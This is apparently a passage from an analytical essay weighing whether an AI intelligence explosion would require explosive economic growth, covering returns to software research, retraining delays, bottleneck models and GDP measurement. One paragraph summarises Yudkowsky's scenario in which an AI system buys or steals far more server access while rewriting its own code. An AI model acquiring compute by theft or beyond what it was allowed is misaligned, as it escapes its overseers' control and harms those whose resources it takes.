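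MIRI argues that an AI system needs some experience of the world, but not necessarily so much that progress slows down. To show how much thinking might matter, it imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster but who still use ordinary computers. It guesses that they might make progress 50 times faster. By contrast, it estimates that giving today's researchers computers a thousand times as fast would speed them up at most fivefold. Nobody has measured either number. If the first guess is right, bottlenecks would remove 95 percent of the potential gain, but the researchers would still make decades of progress in a single year.

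Chollet claims that science has progressed linearly, with physics achieving about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. MIRI broadly agrees about recent science and blames the linear progress on human bureaucracy, but points out that the world economy has grown exponentially. When some input ran short, people found substitutes and growth continued. This is good evidence against Chollet's claim that no self-improving system grows exponentially. It is not evidence against the view that intelligence needs growing resources, because the economy's labour, capital and energy supply were all growing as it overcame these shortages.

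MIRI goes further and asks why an AI system would need human suppliers at all if it could design proteins at will and use them to build machines that copy themselves. But machines that build more machines are a growing stock of capital, so this would still be an economic explosion, even though people played no part in it.

Francis Heylighen, who works in cybernetics, raised a related worry in his reply to Chalmers. As Chalmers reports it, Heylighen fears that AI will leave out embodiment, the way human intelligence depends on having a body in a physical environment. He also suggests that a lack of values, which develop only in a rich environment, could act as a shortage of resources and make an intelligence explosion level off. Chalmers replies that designers can put AI systems into robots and surround them with other intelligent systems, or simulate a body and its surroundings along with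 the brain. His reply shows that embodiment is no barrier in principle, though he concedes that such a simulation might take more resources than simulating a brain alone.

Most of these bottlenecks show that AI needs an economy, but it is less clear that they show it needs a growing one. A larger economy can build ten chip factories at once instead of one, but it cannot necessarily finish the first any sooner. If the obstacle is a factory that takes three years to build, or a transistor already only about ten times as wide as an atom, doubling world output will not remove it. Such delays put a lower limit on what *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the generation time, the time it takes for one improvement in AI to lead to the next. They would slow an intelligence explosion whether the economy was rich or poor.

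### Data from real use

AI companies also depend on the rest of the economy for data about how well their systems work. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that this dependence would hold back AI systems that had taken over AI research entirely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed thinks that AI systems confined to a data centre would keep raising their test scores without getting better at most of what people do outside it. He warns readers to discount his case somewhat, because he would like it to be true.

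Reed argues from the premise that models get good at what they practise. At one supplier of training exercises, he says, an engineer spends about a week on each exercise, which is meant to correct a single failure seen in a leading model. The internet has a huge supply of practice material for programming, because the text of a program is the finished work. For most other jobs it has only descriptions and advice, and Reed compares training on these to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. No public archive records, step by step, how people negotiated a ceasefire or raised money for a company.

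Reed considers three ways an isolated AI system might manage without such records, and he objects to each. First, it might learn more from each example, but he says this doesn't help where there are no examples. Second, it might practise in simulations, but then it has to judge its own success at tasks it does not yet understand. Even in programming, he notes, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on one well-known test. Simulations also cannot include the preferences that customers reveal only when offered a product. Third, the system might develop a general ability to learn on the job and use it after leaving the data centre. Reed doubts that anyone could tell a good learning method from a bad one without testing it on a wide range of real problems.

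I would not call the records for most jobs as empty as this suggests: that is the weak point.

Medical students learn a great deal from textbooks before they treat anyone, and a model can learn much about which treatments work from published trials. Researchers can also test a learning method on unfamiliar programming tasks, mathematics problems and games, without using the whole economy as a testing ground, though success there might not carry over to running a hospital. Reed's argument is strongest for work whose results depend on how other people react, such as selling, negotiating and fighting a war.

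He also makes an important exception for programming. AI companies are their own customers for it, so they can collect realistic data without selling anything. Much of AI research is programming, and if the exception also covers the rest of AI research, AI systems could keep getting better at it inside the company. They might then be far better than people at designing AI but still poor at managing a factory. In that case, Reed's argument is a reason to expect a narrower intelligence explosion rather than an end to the loop.

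Where his argument does apply, AI must be used more widely, but the economy need not grow. A hospital with a constant budget produces new case records every day, and a company that persuades a thousand hospitals to share theirs gets a thousand times as much data without any rise in national output. Reed acknowledges that an AI company could also build its own factories and record the workers there. Either approach takes time and money, so it could slow an intelligence explosion to the pace at which firms adopt AI.

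### How much the economy would have to grow

Whether the conclusion follows from the three premises depends on how steeply costs rise. In Chalmers's example, 49 rounds multiply intelligence by more than 100. Suppose the first round takes 1 percent of what the economy produces during that round, all rounds are equally long, and output does not grow.

| Rise in cost per round | Cost of round 49 compared with round 1 | Share of output that round 49 takes |
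|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 times | 10% |
| 10% | 97 times | 97% |
| 20% | 6,320 times | 6,320% |

The second premise is true in all three rows, because each gain costs more than the last. But if costs rise by 5 percent a round, the economy could pay for the whole process by moving resources from other uses. If they rise by 20 percent, the final round would cost 63 times the economy's total output, so output would have to grow.

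How fast the economy would have to grow depends on how long each round takes. If AI can take at most 10 percent of output, then in the 20 percent case output must rise 632-fold between the first round and the last. That requires growth of about 14 percent a year if each round takes a year, but fivefold growth every year for four years if each round takes a month. The conclusion holds when rounds get shorter, as they do in an intelligence explosion, because the economy would then have to grow faster and faster to keep up.

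Better software can also lower costs. If each round also lets the same chips do 10 percent more research, a 20 percent rise in cost per round shrinks to about 9 percent, and round 49 costs 65 times as much as round 1 instead of 6,320 times. A 5 percent rise becomes a fall, and round 49 costs about a tenth as much as round 1.

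## The view that software can improve without economic growth

If better software keeps reducing the computing power needed for each gain in intelligence, an intelligence explosion might need no more chips than AI companies already own. This view builds on the work of Yudkowsky, who treated using intelligence to produce more intelligence as an investment and asked what it returns. He thinks the dispute over an intelligence explosion is mainly about how high these returns are.

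### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its course depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting uranium atoms. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. Yudkowsky uses this as a simple starting point, without claiming that intelligence behaves like uranium, and then describes what might happen at three values of an equivalent *k* for thinking machines.

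With *k* well below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". For example, if performance rises only with the logarithm of the computing work invested, a system that invests 1,000 units gets back 6.908. Adding these to its investment raises the return only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. With *k* just above 1, machines join a world economy that already reinvests its gains, and growth speeds up gradually as they take over more of the thinking. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, but defends the possibility that *k* is far above 1, so that one system could quickly surpass all others.

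The delay before a gain can be reinvested also matters. Fermi's reaction had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky borrows the word "prompt" for an AI system that can reinvest its gains quickly, "without the need to build new chip factories first". Gains that do require new chip factories are like the late neutrons, in that they may keep the process going, but only as fast as the factories can be built.

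His scenario is not strictly a software-only explosion, because the system may buy or steal access to far more servers, a form of reallocation, as well as rewrite its own code. It invents molecular machinery and starts building faster processors only later, when the easy improvements run out.

Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence for high returns. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as one might expect if each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last. He admits that this version of the argument is heavily simplified. It is also weak support for a software-only explosion, because evolution made brains much larger over the same period as well as reorganising them.

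### How fixed hardware can do more research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave the argument its modern form in 2025, in a paper for Forethought, an Oxford research institute that studies the effects of AI. They used data from machine learning, whereas Yudkowsky had drawn on chess programs, evolution and economic history. Their argument starts with AI systems that can do all of an AI company's research, so each gain in efficiency lets the company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Progress accelerates if 200 AI researchers find the next doubling of efficiency sooner than 100 found the last one, and slows down if the next doubling is so much harder that it takes them longer.

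Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated what would follow if AI could replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. A company with 1,000 researchers would then have 30,000 AI researchers doing the thinking of 900,000 people. They assume the company buys no more chips after that, so the AI researchers must share a fixed amount of compute for their experiments. They also assume it never pauses to check that its systems are safe or to let its staff catch up.

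"Software" here covers training algorithms, data, fine-tuning, and the surrounding programs that help a model use tools or spend longer on a problem. Davidson and Houlden assume that such improvements account for half of recent AI progress and extra compute for the other half. However, estimates of past software gains are uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some statistical assumptions can change some of these estimates by almost a factor of ten. Most of the gain may also come from better data rather than new algorithms. If so, the loop depends on AI systems producing better data for themselves, which Reed doubts they can do for most work outside programming.

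### Software, chip technology and industry

AI systems could also improve the supply of compute. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems write better AI software. In the chip technology loop, they design better chips for existing factories to make. In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials and build and run more factories.

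Each loop will probably start while the earlier ones are still running, so the authors expect an explosion to take one of three forms. The table gives their rough guesses. "Effective compute" treats better software as if it were extra chips, so a program that does the same work with half as many chips counts as a doubling. The chances of acceleration leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

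| Type of explosion | Loops involved | Longest delay | Possible gain in effective compute | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Months, to train a new model | 10^12 times | about 50% |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Many months, to make a stock of new chips | 10^18 times | about 75% |
| Full-stack | All three | Years, to build chip factories | 10^23 times | about 90% |

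The three types of explosion would require very different changes in the economy. A software explosion could happen inside one company. An AI-technology explosion would need chip designers and manufacturers in several countries to cooperate, but they could keep using much the same factories. A full-stack explosion needs mining, construction and power generation to expand rapidly, so it would probably be an economic explosion as well.

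Davidson and colleagues expect software to come first because the work takes place entirely on computers and AI companies can record how their own staff do it, which gives them the data to automate it. They consider chip research harder to learn from outside, because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at other firms and researchers have to test their ideas on physical equipment. Chip production also needs capable robots, and robotics has advanced slowly.

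Software also has the shortest delays. In early 2025, training a leading model took about three months. Manufacturers can start making a new chip design within weeks, but by one estimate, replacing the existing stock of chips would take about a year. Building a new factory takes several years. So even if AI systems took over software and chip research on the same day, most of the early progress would come from software. This is a good reason to think an intelligence explosion could begin without an economic one. Whether it could continue depends on the returns to software research.

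### The condition for acceleration

Let *S* be the efficiency of software and *C* the amount of compute. The number of AI researchers that a company can run is then proportional to *S* × *C*. Suppose that

growth rate of *S* is proportional to (*S* × *C*)^*a* / *S*^*b*

The exponent *a* measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. It is usually below 1, because people who work at the same time often duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent *b* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

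The returns to software research, *r*, equal *a* / *b*. To see why, suppose that cumulative research effort doubles at regular intervals. Software can grow steadily only if the extra effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty, which requires software to double *a* / *b* times whenever cumulative effort doubles. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5, for example, software doubles 1.2 times. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that hiring twice as many researchers does not immediately make software twice as good, because software builds on all the work done so far.

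When compute is fixed, the growth rate is proportional to *S*^(*a* − *b*), so it rises as software improves if *a* is larger than *b*, which is the same as *r* being above 1. Each doubling of *S* takes 2^(*b* − *a*) times as long as the one before. With *b* at 0.5, that is about 0.93 times as long if *a* is 0.6 and about 1.07 times as long if *a* is 0.4. In the table, the first doubling takes 100 days.

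| Doubling of software efficiency | *a* = 0.6, *r* = 1.2 | *a* = 0.4, *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 days | 100 days |
| 11th | 50 days | 200 days |
| 21st | 25 days | 400 days |
| 31st | 12.5 days | 800 days |
| Time for the first 30 doublings | 3.6 years | 26.7 years |

Thirty doublings make software about a billion times more efficient. In the last column, progress never stops but keeps slowing down, so it is not an explosion. In the middle column, the intervals add up to a little over four years no matter how many doublings there are, so *S* goes to infinity by then, as in Yudkowsky's example of a speed explosion.

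The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates but not how sharply. With *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 1, *r* is again 1.2, but each doubling of software takes 0.87 times as long as the last, so the pace doubles after five doublings instead of ten.

Davidson and Houlden use a slightly more detailed equation, in which research needs both thinking and compute for experiments. When more AI researchers share the same chips, each can run fewer experiments, so Davidson and Houlden reduce *a* to account for this. They define *a* as λ × α, where λ reflects duplicated effort and α the importance of thinking relative to experiments. If α is 0.6, doubling the amount of thinking without adding compute counts as about 1.5 times as much research. After this adjustment, their median estimate of *r* is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*,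 from 80,000 Hours, also concludes that *r* could be below 1 but has a good chance of being higher.

The answer also depends on what counts as a doubling of software. Some improvements let more copies of a system run, and others make each copy cleverer. Davidson and colleagues count either kind as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. This makes *r* more relevant to intelligence but harder to measure, since someone has to judge how many ordinary researchers a cleverer one is equivalent to.

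### How much compute could make up for low returns

If *r* is below 1, software progress can still keep its pace as long as compute grows. In the equation, (*S* × *C*)^*a* has to rise as fast as *S*^*b*. Writing *g* for growth rates, this means that *a* × (*g*_S + *g*_C) must equal *b* × *g*_S, and so

*g*_C = (1/*r* − 1) × *g*_S

For software to improve at a steady rate, compute has to grow as fast as software when *r* is 0.5, and a quarter as fast when *r* is 0.8. When *r* is 1.2, a company could lose half its chips every time software doubled six times, and software would still improve at a steady rate.

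Suppose that *r* is 0.8 and software doubles every 100 days. Compute must then double every 400 days to sustain that pace. AI compute has recently grown faster than that without an economic explosion, doubling every seven months according to World Commerce Review. So even with returns slightly below 1, software progress would not immediately depend on an economic explosion. If extra chips also allow more experiments, compute can grow somewhat more slowly.

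Lasting acceleration is much more demanding. With *r* at 0.8 and compute growing at a constant rate, software growth can rise for a while if it starts low, but it levels off at four times the growth rate of compute. For software growth to keep rising beyond that, compute growth has to keep rising too. Matching the middle column of the table would take one doubling of compute for every two of software. Compute would have to double in 193 days at first, and in 24 days after software had doubled thirty times. By then, 3.6 years after the start, the company would need about 33,000 times as many chips as it began with.

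Reallocation could provide part of the extra computing. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, that this share could perhaps rise a hundredfold, and that chips of the current kind could become about 200 times more energy-efficient. Together these changes would allow about 20,000 times as much computing, which is less than the 33,000 times needed, and both would have to happen in under four years. The first ten doublings of software would be easier, because they need only 32 times as much computing over two years. If returns are below 1, existing resources could support a short acceleration, but a long one would need industry to expand explosively.

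AI systems might produce some of that growth in compute themselves. Davidson and colleagues explain that the values of *r* for loops that run together add up, and that progress accelerates if the total is above 1. If software research contributes 0.8, chip research has to contribute 0.2 to keep progress steady. Compute then doubles 0.2 times for every 0.8 doublings of software, or a quarter as often, which agrees with the formula. A contribution above 0.2 from chip research makes progress accelerate even without more factories, though at the slower pace of chip manufacturing.

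### Limits to efficiency

Software cannot improve forever, because a given set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, and one of them must be the best. Forethought estimates how far off this limit is by comparison with the human brain, which performs about 10^24 calculations while a person grows up and learns. If developers train the first AI system at the level of top human experts with 10^29 calculations, its training will be about 100,000 times less efficient than human learning.

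Forethought expects that software could also do better than the brain. People spend little of their time in focused study, often learn from poor material, and have brains that evolution shaped by blind search under biological constraints. Allowing a factor of 10^4 to 10^10 for such gains gives a total of 10^9 to 10^15, with a midpoint of 10^12, or about 40 doublings. The estimate assumes that one machine calculation is worth one calculation in the brain. It also leaves out the work evolution did to produce the brain's structure at birth, and AI developers may have to use compute to find an equally good one.

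Progress would slow long before software reached the limit. Davidson and Houlden model this by subtracting a fixed amount from *r* every time software doubles, so that *r* reaches zero at the ceiling. If *r* starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 40 doublings away, they subtract 0.03 each time, and *r* falls below 1 after about seven doublings, when software is roughly 100 times more efficient. With *a* at 0.6, the pace of progress peaks only about a third above where it began. If *r* starts at 2 instead, progress accelerates for 20 doublings, a millionfold improvement.

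Davidson and colleagues' forecast of rapid progress depends heavily on the jump in speed when AI systems first take over the research. They estimate this initial speed-up at between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. Because they attribute half of past progress to software, eight times the usual software progress amounts to four years of overall progress in one year, even without further acceleration. They give a probability of about 60 percent that software alone will compress more than three years of overall progress into less than one, and about 20 percent that it will compress more than ten. They would call a large enough jump an intelligence explosion even if progress did not accelerate afterwards, but a jump alone would not meet a definition that requires self-sustaining acceleration.

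These results are sensitive to guesses about the ceiling, which Davidson and Houlden place between 10^6 and 10^16 times the initial efficiency. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* on the web forum LessWrong, one of them accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider, and that very dramatic explosions deserve a higher probability than the simulation gave them. A low ceiling might lead to what Davidson and colleagues call a bumpy scenario, in which software improves rapidly by a factor of about 1,000 and then slows down until better chips and new factories allow further rapid progress. In that case an intelligence explosion could start without an economic explosion but would need one to get much further.

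### Retraining models from scratch

A company has to train a new model to benefit from a better training algorithm. If that always takes three months, the loop in which AI improves AI software might never speed up. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that efficiency gains can shorten training too. An algorithm that needs half as much compute can train a more capable model in the same time, or an equally capable one in half the time.

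The note assumes that software has to double about five times before the pace of software research doubles. For the whole loop to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long. The company can use one more doubling to shorten training instead of making the model more capable, so the pace doubles after six doublings instead of five. Retraining delays the acceleration by about 20 percent but does not prevent it. Retraining matters more when progress would otherwise accelerate very sharply. If one doubling would be enough to double the pace without retraining, the company would need two with it.

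Retraining causes a longer delay if AI takes over research suddenly, before training runs have had time to shorten. Forethought also built a simple model of this case, in which software research is already about ten times as fast as it was in early 2025. The table shows how long software then takes to reach infinity, which stands in for whatever its real limit would be. The cases with faster acceleration also start with faster research.

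| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

If the first training run takes 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long, partly because the company now uses half its chips to train new models instead of doing research. But it needs no additional chips in any of these cases, so retraining slows the software explosion without making it depend on economic growth.

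Some improvements avoid the delay because they take effect without a new training run, such as better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a model. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that selected improvements of this kind have had the same effect as using 5 to 30 times as much training compute. However, Forethought assumes that a company can shorten training by spreading the work over more chips, and concedes that retraining could slow an explosion much more if this doesn't work.

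## The view that intelligence can soar while measured output does not

A software explosion inside one company might at first change little in the rest of the economy, and some economists think this could remain true for years. They expect machines to become vastly better at mental work but doubt that output will grow nearly as fast. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, predicts an intelligence explosion that will speed up science. But it expresses doubt about explosive growth in GDP (gross domestic product, the usual measure of a country's output), partly because growth of even 3 percent a year is already hard to sustain in rich economies.

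The economists Moll and Imas (2026) make the fullest recent case for this view in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They write that a "capabilities explosion" is already happening and will continue, but they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, while stressing that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast. They have also bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. This bet is safer than their claim about 10 percent growth, because they would win it even if growth reached 12 percent.

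Their "capabilities explosion" may be less than an intelligence explosion. As evidence that the capabilities explosion has begun, they link to OpenAI's announcement of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids. Such a solution would be a great leap in what machines can do, but it would not show that AI systems are improving one another at a rising rate.

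Moll and Imas ask readers to decide how much richer a country will be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, more than double the current rate of about 2 percent. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate would make the country a hundred times as rich. Growth also has to build up from its current rate. If it stayed at 2 percent for five years, it would have to average about 6 percent over the next ten for output to double within the 15 years. This exercise is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it is not evidence about AI, since a medieval farmer would have found today's incomes just as hard to believe.

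### The conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that growth could explode in theory. Once machines can replace workers, a standard textbook model produces explosive growth from ordinary-looking values for a few parameters, much as Hanson's model did. They argue that this would happen in practice only if five assumptions all held.

For output to soar, automation would have to be fast and reach the whole economy. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article in The Nightly, reports that the share of work hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent by mid-2025. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so the figures are better evidence of how slowly firms change than of what AI can do now. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference,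 takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

For measured output to soar, people would also have to keep spending heavily on what machines produce. Moll and Imas think much spending may instead go to messy jobs that machines cannot fully take over, to scarce physical inputs, and to "relational goods", which customers value because a person provides them.

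More capable machines raise output only if firms invest in producing it and somebody buys it. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an earlier essay on Imas's blog, describes an imaginary island where machines take over both fishing and coconut picking. The workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The owners want only 10 fish and 10 coconuts each, 200 units in all, so the machines produce far less than the 10,000 units they could. Demand would recover if the owners wanted yachts or more machines, or if a government taxed them and paid the workers an income.

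The fourth assumption is that AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value. An attack that shuts down a power grid stops factories that were otherwise working. But attacks would have to be frequent or very large to hold growth down year after year.

Finally, AI would have to automate research enough to make technology advance explosively. The economist Luis Garicano doubts this in Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, although he thinks AI may matter as much as the industrial revolution. He argues that however many cancer drugs AI invents, each will still need years of clinical trials and regulatory approval. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from an institute run by the AI company Anthropic, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) build a similar limit into a model of the US economy, where physical tasks hold research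 back. Even in their most extreme scenario, faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030. They call this a likely lower bound because the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation.

The same model casts doubt on the claim that all five assumptions are necessary. In its extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15 percent a year, even though research contributes little and robots do not improve. The growth comes from machines taking over existing work very quickly. So a few years of double-digit growth do not seem to require explosive research, though sustaining that growth may.

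### How scarce inputs hold back output

The argument about spending rests on a more general one about bottlenecks, which Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, machines take over a growing share of tasks, but growth can remain limited even as that share approaches 100 percent, because output comes to depend on tasks that are essential but hard to improve.

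A small example shows why. Let *A* be machine intelligence and *K* everything else that production needs, such as laboratories, building workers and land. Suppose that

output = 1 / (1/*A* + 1/*K*)

and that *K* stays at 1. The last column of the table assumes competitive markets, where each input earns what it adds to production.

| Machine intelligence *A* | Output | Gain over the row above | Share of income that goes to machine intelligence |
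|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | | 50% |
| 10 | 0.909 | 82% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 9% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Machine intelligence grows a thousandfold, but output does not quite double, and even infinite intelligence could not raise it above 1. Thinking becomes so cheap that people spend almost nothing on it. Doubling *K*, by contrast, would now raise output from 0.999 to 1.996.

The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In this formula it is 0.5. When the elasticity is below 1, each input is of limited use without the other, like flour and eggs in a recipe. When it is above 1, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, a thousandfold rise in *A* multiplies output by about 2 when the elasticity is 0.5, by about 32 when it is 1, and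 by about 266 when it is 2.

Korinek and colleagues also choose 0.5 for the elasticity between tasks, but report estimates both below and above 1. They add that Jones and Tonetti, who study how much past growth came from automation, assume an even lower value. The evidence comes from economies where people did most of the thinking, so it may not apply to one where machines can do nearly all of it.

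The example also holds *K* fixed, which is a strong assumption. If half the workforce did mental work and all those workers moved into building, nursing and laboratory jobs, *K* could as much as double, and output would end up about four times its starting level. But retraining a software engineer as an electrician takes time, and in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030 for this reason.

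Bottlenecks can also disappear. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that get better at each task as the economy accumulates data. At any moment, production requires both the tasks that people do and the tasks that machines do. But machines can replace people entirely within a task once they are good enough at it, so the bottlenecks matter less over time. Data and capital together then produce runaway growth, although neither could do so alone. This depends on useful data existing for the remaining tasks, which Reed doubted for most jobs outside programming.

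The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. A version of the bottleneck formula fits both figures if writing code accounts for about 36 percent of the cost of a release, and testing, design and decisions about what to build account for the rest. Even unlimited free code would then raise releases by only about 56 percent. This is a rough fit to two figures, and developers may yet automate the other steps. But software should be one of the easiest industries for AI to transform, so such a large gap between the growth in coding and the growth in releases is good evidence for the bottleneck argument.

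### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus looked for early signs of an economic explosion in US data. He observed that rapid progress in computing need not affect total growth, since consumers also need goods that computing cannot replace, such as food. The cost of a standard computation had fallen by about 53 percent a year since 1940. Yet multifactor productivity, the output obtained from a given amount of labour and capital, rose by only 1.3 percent a year from 1949 to 2014, and its growth slowed slightly over that period. This is the clearest historical case of a machine ability soaring while output did not, though people still did most of the thinking.

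Nordhaus modelled how the pattern could change, treating computers and software as "information capital" whose productivity rises by 10 percent a year. If the elasticity of substitution between this capital and labour is below 1, capital's share of income shrinks and growth slows. If it is 1.25, information capital gradually takes over production. Because information capital also produces more of itself, growth then accelerates without limit, and the acceleration becomes extreme after about 70 years.

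Six signs to look for follow from the model, and Nordhaus added a seventh, that consumers might shift their spending towards goods that are rapidly getting cheaper. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) has since updated some of the tests. It compares recent data with the range expected from pre-2020 patterns and grades the evidence. The last column gives its grades, as of 1 July 2026, for the indicators that most closely match these signs.

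| Sign of an approaching singularity | Present in 2015? | Evidence in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts to goods with fast-falling prices | No | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth rises | No | Neutral |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Yes | Strong |
| Capital goods get cheaper at a rising rate | No | Not tracked |
| Capital grows much faster than output | No | Not tracked |
| Information capital takes a rising share of all capital | Yes | Mild to strong |
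| Wages grow faster | No | Not tracked |

Nordhaus extrapolated the two positive trends and concluded that growth would not pass 20 percent a year for about a century. The Stanford researchers track twelve indicators and likewise see "no decisive evidence of transformation". They grade six as neutral, including output growth and two measures of productivity, four as mild evidence of transformation, and two as strong evidence. Those two, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock, continue upward trends that began well before recent AI. Nordhaus found similar trends in 2015, so their continuation is weak evidence that AI has changed anything since.

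The researchers dropped Nordhaus's test of the capital-output ratio because they disagree about whether an explosion would raise or lower the ratio, which makes the test of little use as a warning. Certain kinds of capital might multiply before output rises, which would raise the ratio. But in an economy that largely runs itself, each machine should eventually produce more, so the ratio would fall.

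Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports an expert's view that the United States has entered the "harvest phase" of a J-curve, after productivity growth doubled in 2025. On a J-curve, a new technology first lowers measured productivity while firms spend time and money reorganising, then raises it. If the expert is right, the gains are only beginning. But Stanford's July update found no break in productivity growth, and even if growth doubled from one or two percent, it would still be far below ten percent.

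None of these tests can detect an intelligence explosion directly. Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model, although the rate of innovation never changes, because steadily improving capital replaces labour. Conversely, AI systems could be improving themselves at a rising rate inside a laboratory while every indicator in the table stayed flat. The negative results therefore fit both the view that intelligence can soar while output does not and the simpler view that intelligence has not yet started to soar.

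### What GDP leaves out

Measured output may also fail to explode because GDP measures the wrong thing. In an August 2026 essay, the economist Philip Trammell argues that GDP could stagnate while technology and prosperity explode, or explode while they do not. He does not base this on the usual complaints that GDP leaves out housework, free goods or better health, which he thinks statisticians could correct in principle.

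Trammell objects to the usual way of calculating real growth, which is growth after removing the effect of changing prices. The calculation averages the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending. If a good takes 20 percent of spending and its quantity rises by 1 percent, it adds 0.2 percentage points to total growth. Trammell shows that this works well if everyone has the same tastes and richer people buy the same mix of goods as poorer people, only more of each. Real people do not behave like this. For example, someone who is starving spends a far larger share on food than a billionaire does.

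Inventing a new good can lower measured growth. Suppose, in a version of Trammell's example, that an economy produces only food, and food output grows by 10 percent a year. Someone invents the string quartet, and people start spending half their income on concerts, but the number of concerts stays constant. Measured growth falls to 5 percent, although people are better off because they can now hear music. Measured growth also depends on the order of events. If plentiful food leads people to spend a larger share of their income on concerts, a 10 percent rise in concerts adds more to measured growth after the food boom than before it.

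GDP still tracks prosperity well across countries and within a country over time, but Trammell claims that it does so poorly across possible technological futures. He writes that if we could learn which of two futures would come about by 2046, we should often hope for the one with slower GDP growth. His examples show that GDP and prosperity can diverge, but how often they will depends on which technologies arrive, and he does not give probabilities for those.

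This argument differs from the one about bottlenecks. GDP correctly excludes a cancer drug still waiting for its trials, because nobody can buy it. In Trammell's example, people do enjoy something new, but the growth rate doesn't reflect it.

Nordhaus considered the related suspicion that official figures miss much of the benefit of computers and the internet. Businesses bought most information technology, and any gain to them would appear in the productivity of their own industries. Consumers' purchases were about 2.5 percent of GDP. If statisticians understated productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year, total growth would be about 0.25 points too low. (Nordhaus gives 0.025, which seems to be a slip.) An error of either size is far too small to hide explosive growth, at least while consumers spend so little on these products.

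Accounting rules also distort measured output. According to the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026), companies often record the cost of training large models as a running expense rather than an investment. But GDP does count their enormous spending on data centres, so it can exaggerate AI's contribution at first and later understate the benefits that spread to other firms. For example, a construction boom could raise GDP before the AI systems in the new data centres have done anything useful.

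Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, made an older case against dating an AI takeoff by GDP in his 2020 essay *Against GDP as a Metric for Timelines and Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that people might lose most of their ability to reduce AI's dangers before world output accelerates at all, so anyone who waited for growth figures to confirm a takeoff could act too late. His argument requires only a delay between capability and output, so it would hold even if GDP were a perfect measure and an economic explosion followed a few years later.

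### Forecasts of double-digit growth

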